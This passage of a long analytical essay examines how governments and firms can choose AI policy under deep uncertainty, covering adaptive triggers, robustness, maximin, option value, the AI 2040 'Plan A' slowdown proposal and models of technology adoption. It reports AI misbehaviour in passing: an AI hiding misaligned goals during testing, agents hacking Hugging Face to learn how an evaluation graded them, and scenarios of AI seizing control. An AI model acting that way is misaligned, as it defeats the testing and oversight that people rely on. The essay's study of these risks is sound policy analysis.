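A plan that can change as evidence comes in will usually hold up in more futures than a fixed one. Planners use adaptive pathways to lay out such a plan. They list the available measures and estimate the conditions under which each would stop meeting the goals. Then they map which measures could replace each one and mark which early choices would rule out later ones. Each switch needs a trigger, an observable event chosen in advance, after which planners will act or reconsider.

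A trigger has to come early enough for the next measure to be ready. Suppose the payment system in the example takes two years to build, and the government needs it when 300,000 people lack comparable work. If that number doubles every year, the government has to start building at 75,000. If it doubles every six months, the government has to start at about 19,000, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary layoffs. The faster the number might grow, the weaker the evidence the government has to act on. This is a good reason to build the payment system now and use the trigger only to start the payments.

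### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply this thinking to AGI, though they rely on judgment instead of modeling the policies. They begin with the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, the government has only paid for expertise and testing earlier than necessary. But hasty rules also do harm that is harder to see. They can favor large firms over startups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument for planning early could also justify almost any amount of precaution.

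Some investments are useful in every scenario. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track what they can do, and forums for international coordination. For developers, they are safety research and evaluation. Other strategies depend on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to workers makes sense only if it is far off. Governments may still choose such policies, but they should state when they assume AGI will arrive and revisit the policies as evidence comes in.

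Different policies also need different triggers. Security policy should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone can buy it. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, and some developers' safety frameworks use the same reasoning. Sarma and colleagues want governments to have access to models before release, and to assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Labor policy can respond to statistics on job losses, wages and productivity, but governments need years to set up the programs, so they have to start before the losses arrive. Support for research, infrastructure and talent should continue steadily whatever the forecasts.

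The last piece of advice, to pay for more AI research and data centers, is the least convincing because it also depends on a forecast. It suits a government that mainly worries about losing its technological lead, but someone who fears an uncontrolled take-off could think the spending would bring one closer.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for rethinking plans that assume AGI is far away: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or largely automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying an automatic response to such events. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This is partly because thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people disagree about what a milestone means when it comes.

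The warning also counts against the softer triggers they recommend. If officials did little after the earlier milestones, a plan that only requires them to reassess may achieve little too. Automatic responses are more realistic where the statistics are well established and the response is routine. A legislature can pass a law today that starts payments when long-term unemployment among office workers reaches a certain level. It would find it much harder to specify in law what to do when AI automates half of AI research.

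### Resilience instead of a forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar list from a different starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that society will adopt it slowly. But they don't want governments to rely entirely on that view, because they doubt experts will ever agree.

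In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using expected value to choose AI policy, because the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated or estimated from past cases. The effects of policies are uncertain too, and sometimes it isn't clear whether a policy would help or harm. They also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a license to develop AI therefore needs a stronger justification than funding defenses does.

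They also think a compromise between the two camps won't work. If the main danger is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), having only a few developers helps because governments can watch them closely. But if the main danger is people using AI to commit crimes or gain power, concentrating development in a few firms makes that danger worse. It also leaves society exposed if someone steals a powerful model or finds a cheap way to train one.

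Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments would act in advance to limit the damage from shocks they can't predict. Most of the measures they propose should help whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers, protecting whistleblowers, building early warning systems and encouraging defenders to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor some riskier measures, which are more competition, several regulators instead of one, and open models, which anyone can download and run. They accept that these might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course.

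One test of a policy is whether it would help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions were wrong. Releasing models openly fails this test. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a government that changes course may be too late.

Resilience remains central to their later writing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they should have made clearer that resilience is meant for diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson agrees that AI's economic effects have been normal so far. But he thinks that AI creates dangers that even its developers don't foresee, which would justify stopping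 companies from releasing some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions gain little time, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They argue that governments should use those months to help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix their security flaws. They also want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps prevent biological attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI. This is a good argument for preparing but a weaker one against restrictions, because a few months could be very valuable to a hospital that is still repairing its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

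The events of 2026 further challenged their view. In one incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, responded by seeking a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called resilience the most neglected defense. They also announced a research organization whose work will include studying the prospects for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

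*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the view that AI is a normal technology, but argues that the policy conclusions of people who hold that view may be correct because AI isn't normal, since defenders would fall behind if they slowed down while attackers sped up. We would expect a robust policy to win this kind of agreement from people with opposite beliefs. But the essay also argues that the West should keep control over the direction of AI, which fits poorly with making powerful models available to everyone.

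### Hidden probabilities

The result depends partly on which futures the analysts choose. The revised plan for displaced workers succeeds in 16 of 20 futures, or 80%. If the analysts add two rows, for six and eight million displaced workers, it succeeds in 16 of 28, or 57%, although nothing about the plan or the world has changed. A minister could easily mistake these percentages for probabilities. The climate study by Rennels and colleagues has the same weakness. Its highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and experts disagree about whether it does. Without those models, the case for such fast cuts would be weaker.

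Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that methods like this often have no recognizable rule for making the final choice. They mainly help people set up the decision well. For the reservoirs that supply Boston, for example, analysts first work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the chance of fully meeting the city's demand in a given year below 95%. That divides all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then need to estimate only the chance that the climate will be too dry, not forecast it in detail. The drawback is that "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortage to a disaster.

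The government in the worker example can do the same with a single probability, the chance that retraining alone will fall short. Suppose a ready payment system would prevent $10 billion of harm a year in those futures, net of the payments. The system is then worth its $500 million annual cost if that chance is above 5%. So robust decision making still uses probabilities, but it can require only one or two rough ones.

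### Cheap and agreeable lists

The measures that people call robust are often uncontroversial, such as more experts, better monitoring and more international meetings. But choosing for robustness can also lead to demanding policies. In the climate study, the robust path requires faster cuts than most of the alternatives. The lists for AI are mild because the people who write them usually look for measures that help in every scenario, which is a stricter test than doing acceptably in most of them. In the table at the start, minimax regret favors preparing, but a government that accepted only measures with no downside on any trajectory would not prepare.

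Opponents can sometimes agree on stronger measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan looked for shared ground with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, both sides would keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require independent audits and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. The last measure could be a heavy burden on leading developers if they expect AI to do most of their research.

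Both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but by the middle of 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on any of them in the United States. They blame a slow political system, in which many agencies have to cooperate and many people can block a decision. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. This is a serious problem for resilience, because a policy that works in every scenario is useless if the government can't carry it out. Restrictions may achieve more, even if they are worse in theory.

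### Plans that fail in a take-off

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about recursive self-improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects it to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the view of AI as normal technology "unless and until" something like this causes a sudden break. That is a large exception, because the AI Futures Project wants governments to prepare for that break. Sarma and colleagues likewise concede that many of their recommended preparations may come too late if AGI arrives by 2029, and they would start immediately with whatever governments can do fastest.

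Whether any policy is robust to take-off depends partly on what "robust" means. If a policy has to meet a fixed standard, perhaps none is robust. Every option in the first table has a negative payoff in a take-off, and the revised plan for displaced workers fails whenever AI displaces four million people. Preparing does fairly well if a policy only has to come close to the best available option. But the payoffs in the table are based on the assumption that safeguards would still work against AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, and there is little evidence on whether they would.

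When every plan fails in the same futures, planners should also look for ways to make those futures less likely. For AI, that could mean slowing development or restricting who may build the most capable systems. Lists of robust policies tend to leave these measures out because they are costly if take-off was never going to happen. A government that considers take-off a serious possibility can't rely on such a list alone.

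### What a government and a firm can do with this

A government can begin by asking which trajectory would make each AI policy fail. It should fund measures that hold up on most trajectories, even if they work slightly less well on the likely ones, and say openly which other policies depend on a particular date. Each trigger needs an agency to watch for it, money the agency can spend, and enough time to act. In the worker example, the government would have to build the payment system before knowing whether the country will need it.

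For most firms, the main danger is running out of money. A retailer that replaces its whole customer-service staff with one supplier's AI will do well if AI keeps getting better and cheaper, but it will be in trouble if the supplier withdraws the model or triples the price, or if progress stalls before the AI can handle difficult complaints. Keeping a second supplier and some experienced staff costs money in every scenario, but it protects the retailer against all three problems. The advice for investors is less practical. Sarma and colleagues care more about whether investors as a group hold a variety of bets than about whether each investor hedges, which tells a single fund very little about what to buy.

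A firm can also reasonably choose a plan that would ruin it in one scenario, since its shareholders can own other firms. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI developer whose failure could harm people who own no shares.

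## Guarding first against the worst outcome

A plan can do well in most futures and still lead to disaster in one. People who favor precaution look at that future first. If nobody could recover from the disaster, they want the government to prevent it, even if doing so makes the likelier futures much worse.

The argument for guarding first against the worst outcome is strong in the case of AI. Societies usually make a technology safe by trial and error. Engineers study aircraft crashes, for example, and make later aircraft safer. This may not work for very capable AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo explains that an AI with the wrong goals might realize that it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to. Tests could then miss the most dangerous failures. A society that loses control of very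 capable AI may not get a second attempt, whereas one that builds it too late can still benefit from it. And if Weitzman's theorem is even roughly right, more data won't make the extreme losses safe to ignore.

### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is absurd as a general rule for making decisions. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who gets a much better offer in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker has to turn down the offer.

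The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), agreed that it is usually a poor guide. He thought it reasonable when three conditions hold:

1. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

Harsanyi's New Yorker meets only the third condition. The odds of a crash are well known and tiny, and the new job is much better than the old one.

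Rawls was thinking of people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the same conditions to work out when governments should take precautions against environmental threats. He added that only realistic outcomes should count, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could determine policy. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this.

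*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two motives for focusing on the worst case. Some people do so because the odds are unknown, while others care more about bad outcomes even when the odds are known. As the evidence on AI improves, a minister with the first motive should focus less on the worst case, but one with the second may not.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues for a narrower rule of taking precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two are compatible with maximizing expected value, because they describe mistakes people make when they try to do so.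 Only the third could justify a different rule, so much of Sunstein's principle should appeal even to people who reject maximin.

### A range of probabilities

Maximin ignores whatever forecasters do know. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less drastic rule, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with a set *C* of probability distributions that seem credible, works out an action's expected value under each of them, and judges the action by the lowest result:

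V(*a*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

*p*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in that scenario. The best action is the one with the highest *V*. This rule is the same as maximizing expected value if *C* contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin if *C* contains every possible distribution.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about sensible preferences. The most distinctive assumption is that mixing two equally good gambles never makes things worse. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet on red seems as good as a bet on black. Tossing a fair coin to choose the color gives an even chance of winning regardless of the proportions, so a cautious person may prefer the toss to either bet.

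The rule is easy to apply to the invented payoffs for carrying on, preparing and restricting AI. Suppose the steady trajectory is again twice as likely as the slow one, and the government accepts a range of probabilities for take-off. All three actions do worse as take-off becomes more likely, so the government needs to compare them only at the highest probability in the range.

*Lowest expected payoff of each action, in the same invented units.*

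| Range for take-off | Carry on | Prepare | Restrict now | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0–1% | 15.5 | 14.9 | −3.5 | Carry on |
| 1–14% | 0.3 | 9.0 | −5.0 | Prepare |
| 1–65% | −59.2 | −14.1 | −10.9 | Restrict now |
| 0–100% | −100 | −30 | −15 | Restrict now |

Suppose ten forecasters give take-off a 1% chance and an eleventh gives it 65%. If the government considers the eleventh credible, it restricts, even if a hundred more forecasters agree on 1%. It could exclude the eleventh for a poor track record, but then it would be judging how likely each forecast is to be right, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

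Another economist, Leonid Hurwicz, suggested mixing the worst case with the best:

H(*a*) = α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the decision-maker's pessimism. Carrying on scores 20 − 120α, preparing 19 − 49α and restricting −15α. The government therefore carries on if α is below about 0.014, restricts if it is above about 0.56, and prepares in between. A minister cannot work out what α should be from evidence about AI. The formula also leaves out each action's middle payoff, even if that payoff is the most likely.

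### Plan A

The most detailed public program for putting the worst outcome first is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, the AI Futures Project has it arriving in 2030. The group calls its recommendation Plan A. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarizes its main steps:

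- **2029:** The two governments agree to stop racing. Chip makers and owners of large data centers declare their purchases and sales, and each country inspects the other's sites. Companies pause all new training but keep serving customers with existing models.
- **2030:** Training restarts in the open. Companies publish how they train their models, so outsiders can spot dangerous practices and dozens of firms in many countries can catch up.
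- **2035:** AI matches the top human experts in every field, and companies stop making it more capable. They use it to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.
- **2040:** Once alignment is well enough understood, companies cautiously start building towards superintelligence.

The scenario doesn't require China and the United States to trust each other. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the governments could track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. To discourage cheating, China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

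Delaying superintelligence would not feel like a delay, because in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year. By 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a public dividend supports everyone else. This greatly strengthens the precautionary argument, since society gives up little by waiting for superintelligence if expert-level AI can already supply most of the wealth and medicine that people want.

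In comparing Plan A with the other courses open to the United States, the AI Futures Project objects to racing mainly because the winner would have only a small lead and wouldn't use it to slow down. People would then probably lose control of their AI, and if they didn't, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences. The Project suspects that the heads of AI companies go ahead because each considers himself the lesser evil. It accepts that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but won't advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship.

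Eli Lifland, one of the authors, has quantified the comparison, and Hamamoto reports the figures. Lifland assumes that the United States starts to pursue each plan in early 2029.

*Lifland's estimates for each plan.*

| Plan | What the United States does | AI doesn't seize control | Great future |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% |
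| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% |
| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. If that is right, a government that maximizes expected value would choose Plan A without any special rule against the worst outcome, because the plan has both the lowest chance of disaster and the highest chance of a great future. Strict maximin would rank all four plans equally, because AI might seize control under any of them.

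A stricter option is to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that halts dangerous advances until developers can make them safely. People could go on using today's AI. Kokotajlo mainly worries that the agreement would eventually collapse and development would then resume at full speed. As precedents, Alexander cites New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and ended in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine strained it, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Under Plan A, researchers would at least have had better AI to help them with alignment before a collapse. But the AI Futures Project conceded in an online discussion that a full stop "might even be better than Plan A".

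### Dangers of restriction

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strongest form of precaution, under which regulators must act against possible harm even without evidence that it is likely. Sunstein objects that nobody can be cautious about everything at once. Every course of action has some risk, so the principle forbids doing nothing, regulating strictly and everything in between. His *Paralyzing Principle* still accepts that paying to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense.

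Restricting AI could lead to many avoidable deaths. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that AI could bring medical advances that drastically extend healthy life. About 60 million people die each year. If AI halved that number, as in one version of Jones's model, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.37% of the world's population. A ten-year delay would then have to cut the chance of extinction by about 3.7 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lost. It easily could on Lifland's figures, but not on the expert panel's 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, even if it removed the whole risk. The calculation favors going ahead because it ignores future generations. It also assumes that AI does nothing for medicine during the delay, whereas Plan A would use expert-level AI to work on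 diseases in the 2030s.

A country that restricts AI may also lose ground to a less careful rival. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. This is probably the most serious practical objection, and better inspection technology can't resolve it. Plan A's proponents hardly deny the problem. They put the chance that something like the plan happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo admitted in Axios' *First look* (2026) that their audience would probably not listen.

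Even an agreement that works at first could make a later failure worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that compute would keep growing during Plan A's slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, AI could improve itself perhaps ten times faster than it would have before. It adds that the banned algorithms would be public by then, and many more companies and countries would have the means to use them.

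Kokotajlo answers that governments can destroy data centers but can't uninvent an algorithm, so it is safer to hold back algorithms and let compute grow. Extra compute would also make it practical to use safer designs that need ten times as much. Still, he takes the objection seriously and would be happy with a version of the plan that bans new data centers instead.

### What precaution can still offer

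Defenders of precaution can reply that it leads to the paralysis Sunstein describes only if every conceivable harm is treated alike. If only realistic threats count, many objections to any given safeguard disappear. This reply is less useful for AI than for most technologies, because there is a realistic threat that safeguards will make a developer lose a race to a careless rival.

They can also compare how likely a catastrophe is under each option. Suppose credible estimates of extinction run from 1% to 30% if the race continues and from 1% to 10% under a verified slowdown. Maximin ranks the two options equally, but maxmin expected utility favors the slowdown unless its other drawbacks are extreme. Unlike maximin, this rule requires the government to estimate probabilities, or at least their upper limits.

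Some philosophers would give up the search for a single principle of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than any one principle does. For AI, this would mean judging each safeguard, such as slower training, outside inspection or the ability to shut systems down, on its own merits.

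### Whether the conditions hold for a government

Rawls's first condition mostly holds for governments, because they face deep uncertainty about AI. The third holds if extinction is a realistic possibility, as many people building AI believe it is.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. People in rich countries may not need much more wealth, but people with incurable diseases and countries where most people are poor have a great deal to gain from faster progress. The condition also presupposes that caution guarantees an acceptable minimum, but Britain could forbid all AI training at home and still suffer from a take-off that began in California.

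The United States and China together could come much closer to a guarantee, since they and their allies control almost all production of advanced chips. Verification is so important to Plan A because it would let a government rely on others holding back instead of just hoping they will. Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan. So even the two strongest governments can't fully meet Rawls's conditions, but they can follow Sunstein's weaker advice and give up a good deal to make the worst outcome less likely. Neither has to wait for the other to begin. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress.

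### Whether they can hold for one firm

An AI developer acting alone can't rule out a catastrophe by stopping, because a rival may still cause one. Its worst outcome is therefore the same whether it stops or races. Suppose the developer loses 100 units in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If there is no catastrophe, it gains 10 by racing and loses 5 by stopping. Maximin gives a tie at −100, and racing is better whenever the worst doesn't happen. A developer could therefore follow Rawls's maximin rule and still race.

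Maxmin expected utility can favor stopping, but only if stopping greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the highest credible chance of catastrophe is 20% when the developer races, racing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Stopping is better only if it brings that chance below about 7%. A firm with a long lead might expect stopping to do that, but a firm with several close rivals rarely could. It would have more reason to support a rule that also binds its rivals.

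Precaution makes more sense for disasters that a developer can prevent by itself. The developer can improve its security if thieves could steal its most dangerous model, and it can withhold a model that would help a customer design a pathogen. A rival may release a similar model later, but until then the developer's restraint protects people.

For firms that only use AI, Rawls's three conditions can hold for smaller disasters. A hospital that uses AI to prescribe drugs doesn't know how likely the system is to fail during an emergency, and can't accept patients dying if it does. It can guarantee a tolerable minimum by keeping enough pharmacists to work without the AI. If the AI saves only a little money, all three conditions hold, and the hospital should keep the pharmacists.

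## Keeping options open while evidence arrives

A hospital that uses AI to prescribe but keeps its pharmacists can return to its old way of prescribing if the AI fails. The value of keeping such a choice open until more is known is called option value. It gives governments and firms a reason for caution that doesn't depend on assuming the worst. Even someone who weighs every outcome by its probability should sometimes turn down a step that looks worthwhile, because it can't be undone and they will soon know more.

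### Steps that nobody can take back

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of wild land that a government can develop now, develop later or preserve. Once the government develops the land, it can't restore it. It doesn't know how much people will value the wild land in the future, but it will find out before the later decision. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown future benefits with their averages. This understates the case for waiting, because a government that waits can use what it learns to choose.

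Arrow and Fisher called the missing value "quasi-option value". As Fisher (1997) restated it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the formula is

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

*D* and *P* are the later payoffs from developing and preserving, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term, the value of choosing after learning, is never smaller than the second, the value of choosing before.

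In the same year, Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, while studying a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. So option value corrects a mistake in calculating expected value, whereas maximin replaces the calculation with a different rule. Option value doesn't forbid irreversible steps. Developing the land at once may still be best if the immediate benefits are large enough, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value*. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people strongly dislike uneven consumption from year to year.

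Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the same reasoning about companies to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) had already given a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now earns an expected $300. The option to wait a year and build only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so the firm should wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because a year's lost sales would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

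Economists call such an opportunity a real option, because it works like a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price. Some firms seem to invest this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained both when Canadian copper mines expanded and by how much, while the ordinary rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed the cost did not fit the mines' decisions. But mine owners can use a long history of copper prices to estimate what they might learn by waiting, and a firm deciding whether to build a data center for AI has much less evidence for such an estimate.

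### Release now, later or on a small scale

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.8 and yields 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it is bad, yields nothing and causes an irreversible loss of 60. Releasing it at one-fifth scale brings a fifth of the yield or a fifth of the loss. Society has four possible results:

- **Full release now** is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4.
- **Waiting one period and learning the truth** is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because society then releases the technology only if it is good.
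- **Waiting and learning nothing** is worth 0. A later release would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so society never releases it.
- **Release at one-fifth scale, if this reveals the truth,** is worth 7.2. The trial itself loses 0.8 on average, but what it teaches is worth 8.

A firm that receives the whole yield but bears only a quarter of the loss sees things differently.

*Value of each choice to whoever is deciding. All the numbers are invented for illustration.*

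| Choice in the first period | Society | Firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full release | 4 | 13 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 8 | 8 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 5 |
| One-fifth release that reveals the truth | 7.2 | 9 |

The firm prefers full release in every case. It would prefer to wait or start small only if it bore more than two-thirds of the loss.

Being able to learn by waiting also lowers the risk society should accept. If society would learn nothing by waiting, it should release the technology as long as the chance that the technology is bad is below 25%. If waiting would show for certain whether it is bad, that chance has to be below about 14%. Real tests are less reliable. If a good technology always passes but a bad one sometimes does too, waiting is better than full release only if the tests catch a bad one more than two-thirds of the time. An AI that hides its goals during testing,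 as Kokotajlo fears, could easily lower the detection rate below that.

Option value has two definitions, which give different numbers in this example. Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that they are not equivalent, although Fisher had argued that they were. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has decided to wait, which is 8 here. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain over having to choose now or never, which is 8 − 4 = 4. The value of waiting, also 8, already includes the benefit of learning, so adding the quasi-option value to it counts that benefit twice.

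### The case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch when

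extra output today > μλη × (old output forgone + damage net of new output)

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracketed terms cover the whole future after a disaster, discounted to the present.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new technology if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

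Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. But when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

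The 40-year figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The chance of a disaster falls slowly, from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. The new technology also starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting gives up almost no output at first. With these numbers, if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. The model also works only if growth stays below the discount rate, here 4%, so it can't represent a take-off or even the 10% growth in Jones's model. It supports gradual adoption on the slow and steady trajectories much more strongly than any particular timetable.

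Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax equal to the expected harm that a firm doesn't bear would correct both problems. In the release example, this tax would be 0.2 × 45 = 9 for full release, which would lower the firm's value from 13 to society's 4. But the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector, and a single tax rate for the whole economy can't correct the order. The government could instead let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. This requires only a rough ranking of the risks.

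### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption and often gives the opposite advice. In his two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so it is zero if nobody uses AI.

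If society can reverse the adoption, it should adopt fully as long as the chance of harm is no more than

(1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) If *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 39%. Without learning it would be 25%. So even someone who expects AI to do more harm than good on average may want to adopt it, find out and stop if necessary.

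When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes optimists adopt more slowly, but it can still make pessimists adopt faster. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, society should adopt fully if it can't learn, but only about 69% if use brings information. With a 27% chance of harm, it shouldn't adopt at all if it can't learn, but should adopt about 45% if use brings information. Pessimists no longer have this reason to speed up if laboratories can discover the harm without any public use.

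Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985. An oil company can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. They thought the second kind of learning was more common in environmental decisions. AI involves both kinds. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people design a pathogen. The effect of AI on students is harder to test because, as Gans points out, it might weaken their motivation at first but later give them new ways to learn. It makes sense to wait for laboratory tests of risks like pathogen design and to run trials to learn about effects like those on students.

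Even when learning requires use, limited use may be enough. In the release example, a fifth of full scale is sufficient. In Gans's model, however, wider adoption always makes discovery more likely, which accounts for much of his case for speed. A trial also has to limit the damage. If a one-fifth release of a bad technology caused the whole loss of 60, as might happen with a model that anyone can copy, the trial would be worth −2.4 instead of 7.2.

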